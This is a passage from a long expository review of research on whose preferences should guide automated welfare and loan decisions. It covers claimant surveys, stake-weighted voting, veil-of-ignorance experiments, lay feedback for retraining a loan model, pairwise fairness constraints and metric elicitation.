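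In the UK, the researchers told some participants that applicants could appeal to a public servant against the program's decision. These participants believed this, but their preferences did not change significantly. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the research, says that telling participants about the appeal slightly increased their trust in AI, which goes further than the published result. People may still value appeals despite the null result. They may think an applicant is owed one anyway, and someone without an income may not be able to wait for an appeal to be decided.

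The third study, in December 2024, removed the human option. Eight hundred Americans, half of them claimants, each chose between two AI programs thirty times. This was a conjoint study, which varies several features at once to estimate how much each one affects people's choices. The programs cut a wait of 40 working days by up to half and raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 30% to as much as 45%. Halving the wait made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program, but claimants only 11 points. Across all the levels tested, claimants gave speed about 51% less weight than non-claimants did. They also gave accuracy 9% less weight, so a stronger fear of errors cannot explain the difference in this study. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants overlook, but the study could not identify them because the programs differed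 only in speed and accuracy.

Governments like to advertise how quickly they process claims. Before a royal commission investigated Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automation to demand repayments from welfare recipients, the agency responsible boasted in its annual report that it had processed 1.3 million claims in 55 days, a volume that normally took two and a half years. The conjoint study suggests that this speed would impress taxpayers more than claimants.

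### What each group believed about the other

American non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings of the AI program by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' ratings by 4.8 points. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes this first survey as exploratory. For the UK survey, the researchers preregistered the prediction that non-claimants would misjudge claimants' ratings, and they paid participants £0.03 for each guess within five points of the other group's true average. Non-claimants still guessed 4.2 points too high. Claimants' average error was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

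The payment was small, at most 60 pence for 20 correct guesses, but participants earned only £1.60 for the whole survey. Personal experience made no detectable difference either, as non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon guessed no better than the rest.

The conjoint study's results are more mixed. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed (by 8.2 points) and accuracy (by 4.9). Claimants judged non-claimants' interest in speed about right, but underestimated their concern for accuracy by 8.0 points. Dong and colleagues see the same asymmetry here, but claimants made the larger error on accuracy. All three studies support only the more modest claim that non-claimants misjudge claimants, so a well-meaning majority cannot simply vote on their behalf.

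### One set of answers, three verdicts

Suppose 20% of a population claim benefits and rate a proposed AI system at 46 on average, while the other 80% rate it at 52. The government will adopt the system if the average across the whole population is above 50. These figures are invented, but the six-point gap is close to the real gap between claimants and everyone else.

| Rule | One claimant counts as | Average | Verdict |
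|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1 non-claimant | 50.8 | Adopt |
| Both groups equally | 4 non-claimants | 49.0 | Reject |
| By stake, if a claimant has five times as much at stake | 5 non-claimants | 48.7 | Reject |

The first average is (0.2 × 46) + (0.8 × 52) = 50.8. Weighting the two groups equally gives (46 + 52)/2 = 49. Under the stake rule, claimants have a total weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1 and non-claimants 0.8, which gives (46 + 0.8 × 52)/1.8 = 48.7. The verdict changes once a claimant counts more than twice as much as a non-claimant.

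Giving each group equal weight makes a person's influence depend on the size of their group, so it is less neutral than it looks. If only 5% of the population claimed benefits, each claimant would count as much as 19 non-claimants, although a wrongful refusal would harm a claimant no more than if the group were larger. Weighting people by how much they stand to gain or lose avoids this problem, but requires someone to measure those stakes.

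### Equal votes or votes by stake

The usual argument for counting everyone equally is that the state owes its citizens equal respect. Everyone also helps to fund welfare, and almost anyone may one day need it. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) accept equal votes for general elections, where citizens have roughly comparable stakes. They argue that equal votes become disrespectful when stakes are plainly unequal, because a majority with little to lose can then impose a great loss on a minority. They would give people power in proportion to their stakes, which depend on how much a decision affects their interests and not on how strongly they feel about it.

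To show how this could work, they give each voter $i$ a weight in the choice between options $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{weight}_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

Here $I_i$ measures how well the person's interests fare, and $f$ can make a given gain count for more when the person is badly off. If everyone votes in their own interest, the option with more total weight behind it also has the higher sum of $f(I_i)$, because the winners' gains exceed the losers' losses.

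Suppose a system saves tax money and raises the well-being of 80 non-claimants from 100 to 101 each, but its extra wrongful refusals lower the well-being of 20 claimants from 25 to 22 on average. If everyone votes by their own interest and all votes count equally, the system wins 80 to 20. Weighting each vote by the size of the change gives 80 × 1 = 80 in favour and 20 × 3 = 60 against, so the system still wins. Weighting by the change in $f$ of well-being, where $f$ is the square root, gives each non-claimant a weight of about 0.05 and each claimant about 0.31. The claimants then win by 6.2 to 4.0, because the square root gives extra priority to people who are badly off.

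Even supporters of weighted votes disagree about that priority. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that a vote's weight should depend only on how much the decision affects the voter, not on the pursuit of social justice. But they base this view on personal autonomy, which they think matters more to people who have little of it, so in practice they might also give a poor claimant's vote extra weight.

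Another argument for asking claimants is that other people misjudge them. One objection is that claimants are interested parties and might oppose even justified checks that could stop a payment. This is a serious objection to letting claimants alone decide about fraud controls. It has less force against the surveys, which asked claimants to choose between a long wait and a mistaken refusal, both of which affect applicants directly. The only errors in the surveys were wrongful refusals, so claimants had no chance to protect improper payments.

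Claimants also disagree among themselves. When the British participants compared an AI program with an equally fast and accurate public servant, the standard deviation of their answers was 28.7 points, about five times the average gap between claimants and non-claimants. Dong and colleagues also looked for clusters of opinion without using claimant status, and found no clear number of clusters. Claimant status is therefore a poor predictor of a person's answer, and a few claimants on a panel could easily lean the opposite way from claimants in general.

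Deciding who is affected is also hard. The surveys classified people by whether they were currently claiming benefits, so an applicant wrongly refused by the state could count as a non-claimant. People too afraid of a false accusation to apply would also count as non-claimants. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which analyses AI systems as if they were voting rules, lists how to identify stakeholders and assess their relative importance among its open questions.

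Whatever weights it uses, a survey also gives the people who lose by its result less reason to accept it than a referendum would. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, compare building crowdsourced judgements into a model with holding a referendum. Voters in a referendum can debate the proposal, and they know what they are voting for and how the votes decide the result, so the losing side has a political reason to accept it. People who rate cases for a model don't know what policy it will learn from them. An applicant who loses her benefit can reasonably ask why a pattern in other people's ratings should bind her, and her own participation in the survey would not do much to justify it.

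### Taxpayers, experts and officials

Taxpayers can say that they fund the benefits and could have spent the money lost to error or slow administration on something else. This gives them a claim to some influence, but only a weak claim to the final say. Claimants pay taxes too, and allocating influence by tax paid would give the rich the most say over how the state treats the poor. Angell and Huseby, replying to a similar worry about property owners, argue that the amount of money at stake does not measure the strength of an interest. Amsterdam's projected savings from Smart Check, for example, came to less than €3 a year for each resident, while a wrongly refused applicant could be left unable to pay the rent. The public can also protect its money by setting the welfare budget, without choosing the error rate.

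Experts know more than either group about what a model can do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that this knowledge should give experts influence, provided they gain it by persuading others. They reject extra votes for experts, including John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes, because technical knowledge doesn't give someone an understanding of other people's interests or a right to represent them. An expert can estimate how many more people a faster system would wrongly refuse, but whether the time saved justifies those refusals is a moral question, and Schuster and Kilov doubt that anyone can reliably identify moral experts. A biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole, but no such test exists for what rate of wrongful refusals is acceptable.

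Officials have a better claim than experts because they can be made to explain their decisions and elected politicians can overrule them. Officials can also consider people who are missing from any survey. But they answer mainly to an electorate in which claimants are a minority, and they may misunderstand claimants in the same ways other non-claimants do. Dong and colleagues add that caseworkers and developers learn a lot from contact with users but can still give too much weight to certain performance measures.

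### Choosing without knowing one's own position

All these groups know what they stand to gain. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, people choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, suggested choosing principles for AI in the same way, and expected different principles for different kinds of system.

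*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 2,508 people in the UK. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, with fields ranging from sparse to dense, and expected a bonus for the trees on their own field. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, either helping the players with the worst fields or collecting as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, and the others learned it only afterwards.

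In the second experiment, which had 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 2.6. For example, if 40% of people who knew their field made that choice, 63% would make it behind the veil. The odds were multiplied by 9.3 in a smaller first experiment and by 2.2 in a version that participants played live on screen. The veil had no significant effect in the fifth experiment, where participants saw charts of the results but the principles were called only "Principle A" and "Principle B".

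The researchers then assigned each person a new field and asked again. In the second experiment, some of those who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have earned more by switching. Of these, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now had a reason to switch, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their choice.

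Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to thoughts about fairness. In the first experiment, mentions of fairness explained 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained only 6.5%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and "I wanted to be fair" may just be how people describe helping the worst-off. In the fourth experiment, the veil still multiplied the odds by 4.5 even though participants knew that the other players were bots, a result that concern for other people can hardly explain.

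Even behind a perfect veil of ignorance, people could disagree about what to choose. Rawls expected them to protect the worst position, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose whatever gave the highest return overall. In the example of the 80 non-claimants and 20 claimants, average well-being rises by 0.2, so a follower of Harsanyi would accept the system and a follower of Rawls would refuse it. The participants could choose only between these two kinds of principle, although people in some earlier experiments had favoured a mixture, with a guaranteed minimum and as large a total as possible above it.

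The method is harder to apply to welfare than to the game. A player could see from a chart how bad the worst field was, but a comfortable person behind a veil would have to imagine what a wrongful refusal does to someone without savings. British non-claimants misjudged claimants' preferences even when they were paid for accuracy. Hiding people's own positions from them removes a bias, but it doesn't help them understand anyone else's position. The principle "help the worst-off" also doesn't specify whether the worst-off applicant is the one the system wrongly refuses or the one who waits eight weeks without money.

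### Representatives for decision subjects

One way to supply that knowledge is to bring decision subjects into the agencies that buy and regulate AI systems. Lenhart (2026) takes her model from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. The FDA began to work with patients in 1988, after AIDS patients demanded a say in how researchers designed drug trials, and the first patient representative joined one of its advisory committees in 1993. The agency now has more than 200 patient representatives. It trains them and covers their travel costs and lost salary when they attend meetings.

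Under the proposal, representatives would advise on matters that agencies often treat as technical, such as acceptable error rates, which metrics matter, what counts as an AI incident and how people can contest a decision. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government, would consult them before buying a system that makes decisions about people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would involve them in drafting standards for particular uses, such as hiring. Lenhart also offers Congress a draft clause to add to future AI laws. Agencies would recruit representatives through organisations that already know the people concerned, which for hiring software might be job centres and public libraries.

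Under the draft clause, agencies should look for representatives with little or no financial interest in the companies involved, but being subject to the decisions counts as a qualification. This is a sensible way to deal with interested parties. Representatives can also question a supplier, hear the other side and change their minds, which survey respondents cannot do. FDA staff say patients ask questions that nobody else would have raised.

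A few representatives still cannot stand for everyone affected, especially when claimants disagree as widely as the surveys suggest. Lenhart answers that representatives often belong to wider communities and can pass on other people's experiences too. This is reasonable for patients with a particular disease, who usually know what they have and what they are taking. It is weaker for people who don't know that an automated system has judged them, and she acknowledges that there will be some. An agency could reduce the problem by also surveying decision subjects and giving the representatives the results.

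Like Amsterdam's claimants' council, the representatives could give their views but not veto decisions. Patients who advise the FDA have complained that they don't know what effect they have on its decisions, and Lenhart expects continued dispute over how much weight their views should get against trial data. She therefore wants any pilot to evaluate how much the representatives changed the final decisions.

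## Retraining a loan model on what lay people call unfair

Representatives can advise an agency, but its developers still decide how to change the model. Another approach puts people's judgements directly into the training data. In *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) asked 58 people with no background in AI to review a model's loan decisions, then retrained the model on the decisions those people called unfair. The later version of the paper, *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, adds a second study in which 66 people could watch the model change as they worked.

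Earlier results with this kind of feedback were mixed. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) let people adjust the feature weights of a loan model that accepted foreigners at only 72% of the rate for citizens. When the researchers averaged the changes from all 230 people who made any, the ratio rose to 81%, just above the usual minimum of 80%. Applied individually, half of these people's changes raised the ratio and half lowered it. The two groups differed over features such as credit risk and type of loan, but not significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, so much of the effect on foreigners was probably a by-product of opinions about other features.

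### From a complaint to a new model

Taka and colleagues used an open dataset from the lender Home Credit that records whether clients had trouble repaying. They used 49 features, including sex, marital status and age, to train an XGBoost model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees.

In the first study, participants had 20 minutes to explore 1,000 applications. They could see each applicant's details, the model's decision, its confidence and similar applications. They could mark a decision as fair or unfair, and move sliders to change how much each feature should count.

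When someone marked a refusal as unfair, the researchers changed its label to "accept", added the application to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. They likewise changed acceptances marked as unfair to refusals. They tried this with the "unfair" marks alone, then with the "fair" marks too, whose labels they left unchanged, and finally with both kinds of mark plus the feature weights. They also rebalanced the data so that the original loan records would not outweigh the feedback.

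The applications in the first study came from a part of the dataset without recorded outcomes, so the label the researchers flipped must have been the model's own prediction rather than a fact about repayment. When a participant marked a decision "fair", that prediction went back to the model as if it were a repayment record. The sliders also reflected people's wishes only loosely. XGBoost uses such weights only to decide how often a feature is available when it builds a tree, so they do not control whether owning a car helps or hurts an applicant.

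The researchers retrained the loan model in two ways. They trained a global model on all participants' feedback at once, and a personalised model on a single participant's feedback, one case at a time.

The global model combines people's views using a rule that nobody voted on. Suppose six of ten people call a refusal unfair and four call it fair. If both kinds of mark count, the training data gain six copies of the case labelled "accept" and four labelled "refuse". If only "unfair" marks count, the data leave out the four people who called the refusal fair, and would still leave out that group if it had nine people and only one person had called the refusal unfair. A participant who marks 20 cases has about 20 times the influence of one who marks a single case. In the similar interface that Nakao and colleagues built, people marked 6.8 applications as unfair on average, with a standard deviation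 of 7.9, so these differences in influence are likely to be large.

### Small gains in the first study, losses in the second

The researchers measured group fairness by the demographic parity ratio, which should be close to 1, and the average odds difference, which should be close to 0. The latter averages two gaps in acceptance rates between groups, one among people who would repay and one among people who would default. For the second study they added counterfactual fairness, the share of decisions that stay the same when only the protected feature changes.

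The table shows the global models before and after retraining. For the first study, it shows the results of retraining on the "unfair" marks alone, which worked best, and the figures after retraining are calculated from the percentage changes that Taka and colleagues published.

| | Study 1, before | Study 1, after | Study 2, before | Study 2, after | Study 2, after, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
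| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Parity ratio, sex | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Parity ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Parity ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Odds difference, sex | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Odds difference, marital status | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Odds difference, age | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
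| Counterfactual, sex | – | – | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual, marital status | – | – | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Counterfactual, age | – | – | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

In the first study, both group metrics improved for all three features, while accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. The gains were small, and every parity ratio stayed below 0.8. The same model did worse on the outcome test, as the gap between groups in the share of accepted applicants who repay grew by more than half for sex and for age, though these gaps were small to begin with, at 2 and 7 percentage points.

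The two successful metrics were also singled out after the results were known. Three ways of using the feedback and five group metrics gave 15 combinations, and only two of them improved for sex, marital status and age together. If each change had been a coin toss, one combination in eight would have improved on all three by chance, or about two in 15. This comparison is rough because the metrics are related, and some of the improvements were larger than others. But the first study alone is weak evidence that pooled complaints make a model fairer.

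In the first study's personalised models, most people's feedback improved both metrics for sex but worsened them for marital status and age, even though the pooled feedback improved all three. Taka and colleagues suggest that a "wisdom of the crowd" effect may explain the difference. This is possible, but the effect depends on individual errors cancelling out around a correct answer, and nobody has shown that these participants were aiming at the same answer.

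Participants in the first study did not see what effect their feedback had. In the second study, the software retrained a participant's personalised model after every piece of feedback and updated the accuracy, the parity ratio and the odds difference on screen. Participants could undo their last change if they disliked its effect. They reviewed 100 applications and could give feedback only by marking decisions as unfair or changing the weights.

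When the researchers pooled this feedback afterwards, most of the metrics for sex and age got worse. Only marital status improved on all three measures, but adding people's feature weights reversed its gain in the parity ratio. For sex, the parity ratio stayed above the usual threshold of 0.8 when the model was trained on "unfair" marks alone, so Taka and colleagues describe the losses as slight. Adding the weights lowered the ratio to 0.78, so a model that had passed this test before the feedback now failed it.

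Each participant watched a personalised model and never saw this global one. On average, the personalised models did better on some measures. For age, the odds difference fell from 0.34 to 0.32 in these models but rose to 0.39 in the global one. However, the personalised models' average parity ratio for age fell by about 6%, even though it was on the screen the whole time.

### Why the complaints did not add up

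Before starting, participants in the second study chose the statement closest to their idea of fairness in lending. Thirty-one wanted people treated the same whether or not the law protects them, which resembles counterfactual fairness. Twenty-five wanted protected groups not to be disproportionately disadvantaged, and nine wanted similar people to get similar treatment. These ideas can conflict over a single application. If the model refuses a 23-year-old for a short employment history, someone who wants everyone treated the same may be satisfied because the rule applies to everyone, while someone who wants to protect disadvantaged groups may object because it excludes most young people. The screen displayed only group metrics, so the 31 participants who wanted the same treatment for everyone could not see the measure closest to their view.

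Many participants also cared about features that discrimination law ignores. In the first study, more people changed the weight of car ownership than of any other feature, and on average they wanted it to count for much less. They wanted years of employment to count for more. Taka and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about whether an applicant could afford the loan, which 26% of participants in the study by Nakao and colleagues had mentioned as a test of fairness. A person who stops the model from rewarding car owners may well have made it fairer by their own standard, without intending any effect on how it treats applicants of different sexes or ages.

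This explanation works less well for age in the second study. Taka and colleagues thought people might have left age out of their feedback, but 44 of the 66 participants changed its weight, more than for any other feature. The average change was only −1.5%, which suggests that participants made tiny adjustments or changed the weight in opposite directions.

Participants may also have used "unfair" to mean "incorrect". In the study by Nakao and colleagues, 58% of the "unfair" marks were on citizens whom the model had accepted. Some participants may have thought the bank was favouring citizens, and others that it was lending to people who could not repay. The difference matters for retraining, although Taka and colleagues argue that separating fairness from correctness is unhelpful because it puts fair outcomes ahead of fair procedures. If a participant is predicting that someone will default,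 the lender can check the prediction against repayment records and discard it if it is poor. If the participant thinks the lender relied on something irrelevant, the lender cannot use repayment records to refute the objection, and flipping the label is a clumsy way to act on it.

The task was also tiring. Participants in the second study gave it an average score of 17 for mental demand, compared with 7 for physical demand. They described the interface as complex or confusing in 21 comments and complained of too much information or too little time in 17, but praised it as simple and clear in 11. About half said they judged applications by intuition. Taka and colleagues now recommend allowing at least an hour for the task.

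Everyone also saw the applications in the same order, so many people marked the same few. The pooled data therefore repeated some cases, possibly with conflicting labels, and contained little about the rest. This may explain why the global models differed so much from the personalised ones.

The studies cannot separate these causes. They also cannot show whether live metrics help or hurt, because the second study used different people, a much smaller training set and a model that was fairer to begin with. A useful control would be to flip the same number of labels at random, since random errors in the data can also narrow the gaps between groups by lowering a model's confidence in all its predictions. The studies do not show whether participants would have preferred the retrained models, which matters if the aim is to follow their values rather than the researchers' metrics.

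Taka and colleagues consider ignoring people whose feedback makes the metrics worse, partly to guard against people who might deliberately make the model unfair. They recognise that this depends on which metric the developer picks. But if a developer keeps only the feedback that raises the parity ratio, that ratio determines which feedback counts, and the developer could have optimised it without asking anyone.

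### Constraints from pairs of people

Flipping a label can also be the wrong way to correct what a participant finds unfair. Suppose a participant sees that the model accepted a citizen and refused a foreigner with nearly the same finances. She marks the citizen's acceptance as unfair because she thinks the foreigner should have got a loan too. Flipping that label instead trains the model to refuse people like the citizen.

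In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) ask judges about two people at a time, so judges never have to decide who deserves a loan. A judge can answer that the two should get the same treatment, that the first should do at least as well as the second, the reverse, or that no constraint applies. The researchers treat fairness as how people fare relative to one another, and illustrate this with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. After the Columbia University protests of the 1960s, he reportedly complained that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit everyone else as well.

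Researchers had long wanted models to treat similar people similarly, but *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) notes that developers rarely have a measure of who counts as similar. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) also replaces that measure with people's judgements about pairs. It argues that experts find it much easier to say who is equally deserving than to put a number on similarity.

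The answers become constraints on training. Let $h(x)=1$ if a classifier $h$ gives person $x$ the favourable outcome and 0 if it does not. The system may use a mixture of classifiers $D$ and pick one at random for each decision, so that everyone has some probability of success. Jung and colleagues look for the mixture with the fewest errors on the training data $S$:

$$\min_{D,\ \alpha \ge 0} \; \text{err}(D,S)$$

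subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim D}\left[h(x_i) - h(x_j)\right] \le \alpha_{ij} + \gamma \quad \text{for every pair } (i,j)$$

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \frac{w_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}}{|A|} \le \eta$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the share of judges who think person $j$ should do at least as well as person $i$, and $|A|$ is the number of pairs they considered. The developer sets $\gamma$, a gap that is always allowed, and $\eta$, a limit on how much the constraints can be broken overall. Each pair exceeds the allowed gap by $\alpha_{ij}$.

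For example, 60% of judges think Ben should do at least as well as Ana, but the model gives Ana a 90% chance of a loan and Ben 50%. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the excess is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the judges considered four pairs and the model meets their judgments on the other three, the total is 0.6 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.045. This is over a budget of $\eta = 0.03$, so the excess must fall to 0.2, which limits the gap between Ana and Ben to 30 percentage points. The algorithm can raise Ben's chance to 60% or lower Ana's to 80%, whichever causes fewer errors, regardless of which the judges would prefer.

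To solve the problem, the algorithm trains a model, finds the pairs it treats too differently, raises the penalty on those pairs and trains again. The final system draws at random from the models produced in all the rounds. Jung and colleagues prove that its error is at most $2\nu$ above the lowest possible under the constraints, that each pair exceeds its limit by at most $(1+2\nu)/C_\lambda$, and that the total overshoots the budget by at most $(1+2\nu)/C_\tau$. The developer chooses $\nu$, $C_\lambda$ and $C_\tau$, and a stricter guarantee needs more rounds:

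$$T = \left(\frac{2C_\lambda\sqrt{\log n} + C_\tau}{\nu}\right)^2$$

With 5,829 people in the data, $\nu = 0.01$ and both constants set to 20, the error is guaranteed to be within two percentage points of the best possible, and no pair exceeds its limit by more than about five points. The formula requires roughly 190 million rounds for this, though in the experiments the algorithm settled after about 1,000. The proof also assumes that the classification problem is solved perfectly in each round. In practice the solution has to be approximated, as it was in the experiments, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the researchers' results.

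A second theorem covers people outside the training data. If the samples of people and pairs are both large enough for the model's complexity, the average violation among new people will be close to the average in the sample. Both theorems concern how well the system matches the judges' views, and they hold for any set of judgements, including foolish or prejudiced ones.

### Forty-three students and 1,432 constraints

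Jung and colleagues tried the method on 43 undergraduates, using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had COMPAS scores. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants, with each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether they had reoffended. The students judged only whether the two defendants should get the same prediction, so the study did not test answers that put one person ahead of another.

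Some students' constraints could be largely satisfied with hardly any loss of accuracy. For others, almost every step towards satisfying the constraints reduced accuracy about as much as mixing in random predictions would. The number of constraints explained only part of the difference. Among students who chose about 16 constraints, the error rate varied by nearly eight percentage points. The full range was from 32% without constraints to 50% at worst.

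Together the students produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 each. Enforcing all of them strictly gave the worst possible trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But the most accurate model violated the average constraint by only about 25%. Jung and colleagues take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the conflict with accuracy, and that an ordinary accurate model already met most of the students' requests for equal treatment.

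These results are preliminary. The researchers tested the models on their training data, so the second theorem remains untested on people. They also stress that the students were not affected by COMPAS, and suggest prison inmates as more relevant judges. Inmates might pick different pairs, and a different quarter might cause trouble.

### What each method assumes about its judges

Taka and colleagues rely on people to recognise an unfair decision from one file, and treat the opposite decision as the right one. Recognising an unfair decision is hard for someone with 20 minutes and no experience of lending. Jung and colleagues ask people only to compare pairs of individuals, and use data to predict repayment or reoffending. Their judges therefore can't relabel a likely defaulter as a good borrower, which can happen when a decision is flipped. But they also can't object when a model treats everyone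 equally badly, because a lender that refused all applicants would satisfy every pairwise constraint.

The methods also handle disagreement differently. Pooling flipped labels makes sense if people are all trying to report the same truth and sometimes make mistakes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when the people giving feedback on chatbots truly disagree, fitting one model to their answers aggregates their preferences, even if it looks like statistics. The training procedure then settles the trade-offs between their values without anyone having chosen how.

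Jung and colleagues allow for judges who disagree with each other or even contradict themselves. If one judge wants Ana to do at least as well as Ben and another wants the reverse, strict enforcement gives both the same chance. Contradictory views therefore push the model towards treating everyone alike, which always satisfies the constraints but predicts nothing. Raising the budget $\eta$ restores accuracy by letting the algorithm break some constraints. Breaking constraints that few judges share uses the least of the budget, so the algorithm tends to override a minority's objections first.

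Who sits on the panel matters for the same reason. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) proposes panels because stakeholders may not agree to trust any single person to judge fairness. Developers using its method can change how much the panel's objections count without asking the panel anything new. This is convenient, but it lets the developer decide how much disagreement matters.

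### One applicant, sixty-six models

Pooling blurs people's views together, and one alternative is to keep a personalised model for each judge. Taka and colleagues find that feedback has a stronger effect in such models, but they leave open how best to combine them. The second study ended with 66 personalised models, and the bank can give an applicant only one answer. If 40 models would accept her and 26 would refuse, the bank needs a rule for deciding between them.

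The people who judge the model's fairness are also not the people who apply for the loans. Letting applicants bring their own models would not help much either, because most would bring one that approved their own loan, and the bank has limited money to lend.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study one possible rule, random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and then a false one can only hurt them. When everyone agrees, the rule does what they all want.

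This gives the applicant a 40 in 66 (61%) chance of a loan. Another applicant with an identical file could draw a different judge and get the opposite answer, which the nine participants who wanted similar treatment for similar people would call unfair. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, if people's preferences are weighted sums of features, a single model can produce the same average effects as the lottery, which makes the lottery another way of pooling.

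A majority vote among the models is more predictable, but the same 26 people can lose every time. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to choose more deliberately whose views count. Its system, built to detect toxic online comments, models every person who labelled the training data. A developer specifies a jury, for instance half women and half men, and the system predicts how jurors drawn from those groups would vote. Its average error in predicting individual opinions was 0.62, against 1.05 for a standard pooled model.

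When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, they gave non-white and non-binary people a far larger share of the seats than those groups had in the original data, which changed 14% of the decisions. Gordon and colleagues present this as a way to make the choice of whose views count explicit, since no classifier can satisfy every user. The personalised models show who disagrees, which a pooled model hides. But someone still chooses the jurors, and a lender could choose people who share its view of loans.

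## Letting loan applicants choose and write the fairness measure

Taka and colleagues retrained a loan model on people's complaints but judged the result with fairness metrics they had picked themselves. Other researchers let people determine the metric. Some infer it from the choices people make between models, while others explain the standard metrics to loan applicants and let them pick one or write their own.

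### Inferring a metric from choices

People may know which of two lenders they prefer, even if few could say how many extra wrongful refusals they would accept to narrow a gap between two groups. Metric elicitation starts from such preferences. In *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020) have a respondent compare two classifiers at a time, each described by its error rates in every group. They then infer the formula that would produce those answers.

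They assume that this formula has a particular shape. For a lender with two groups of applicants, A and B, it is

$$\Psi = (1-\lambda)(a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2) + \lambda\left(b_1|r_1^A - r_1^B| + b_2|r_2^A - r_2^B|\right)$$

Here $r_1$ is the share of good payers the lender refuses, and $r_2$ is the share of defaulters it accepts. The weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ reflect how bad each kind of error is, while $b_1$ and $b_2$ reflect how bad it is for the groups to differ in that error. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much those differences count relative to the errors. The best lender is the one with the lowest $\Psi$.

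Hiranandani and colleagues find the weights in three stages. They first ask about classifiers with the same error rates in both groups, so that only $a_1$ and $a_2$ can affect the answer. They then find $b_1$ and $b_2$ by asking only about cases where the formula is linear (roughly, where it is clear in advance which group has the higher error rate), and finally they find $\lambda$. Each stage uses binary search, in which every answer rules out part of the range where a weight could lie and the next question divides what remains.

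Suppose the first two stages gave $a_1 = 0.6$ and $a_2 = 0.8$, and the respondent cares only about gaps in wrongful refusals, so $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$. The hypothetical lender with 200 applicants refuses 16.4% of good payers and accepts 21.7% of defaulters, and its rate of wrongful refusals differs by 15 percentage points between the groups. A rival refuses 20% of good payers and accepts 25% of defaulters in both groups. The first lender's weighted error is (0.6 × 0.164) + (0.8 × 0.217) = 0.27, and the rival's is 0.32. If the respondent prefers the rival despite its higher error, her $\lambda$ must be above 0.24. The next question would split the range between 0.24 and 1.

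*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) describes a web interface for a simpler version that covers only the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Once the search narrows the range to 0.05, the respondent answers fifteen more comparisons. She doesn't know that these only check whether the recovered metric predicts her choices.

The check matters because the method assumes that the respondent has one stable metric. Hiranandani and colleagues show that the method tolerates noisy answers, but noise here means occasional departures from a fixed formula. If someone's view changes with the feature under discussion, or during the conversation, the search still returns a set of weights. They also allow the respondent to be a panel or a whole population. A panel may have no formula, since a majority can prefer lender 1 to lender 2, lender 2 to lender 3, and lender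 3 to lender 1.

The method also assumes that people can easily compare tables of error rates, as Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues point out in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022). They describe their web study as the first implementation of the method, which *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* set out in 2018.

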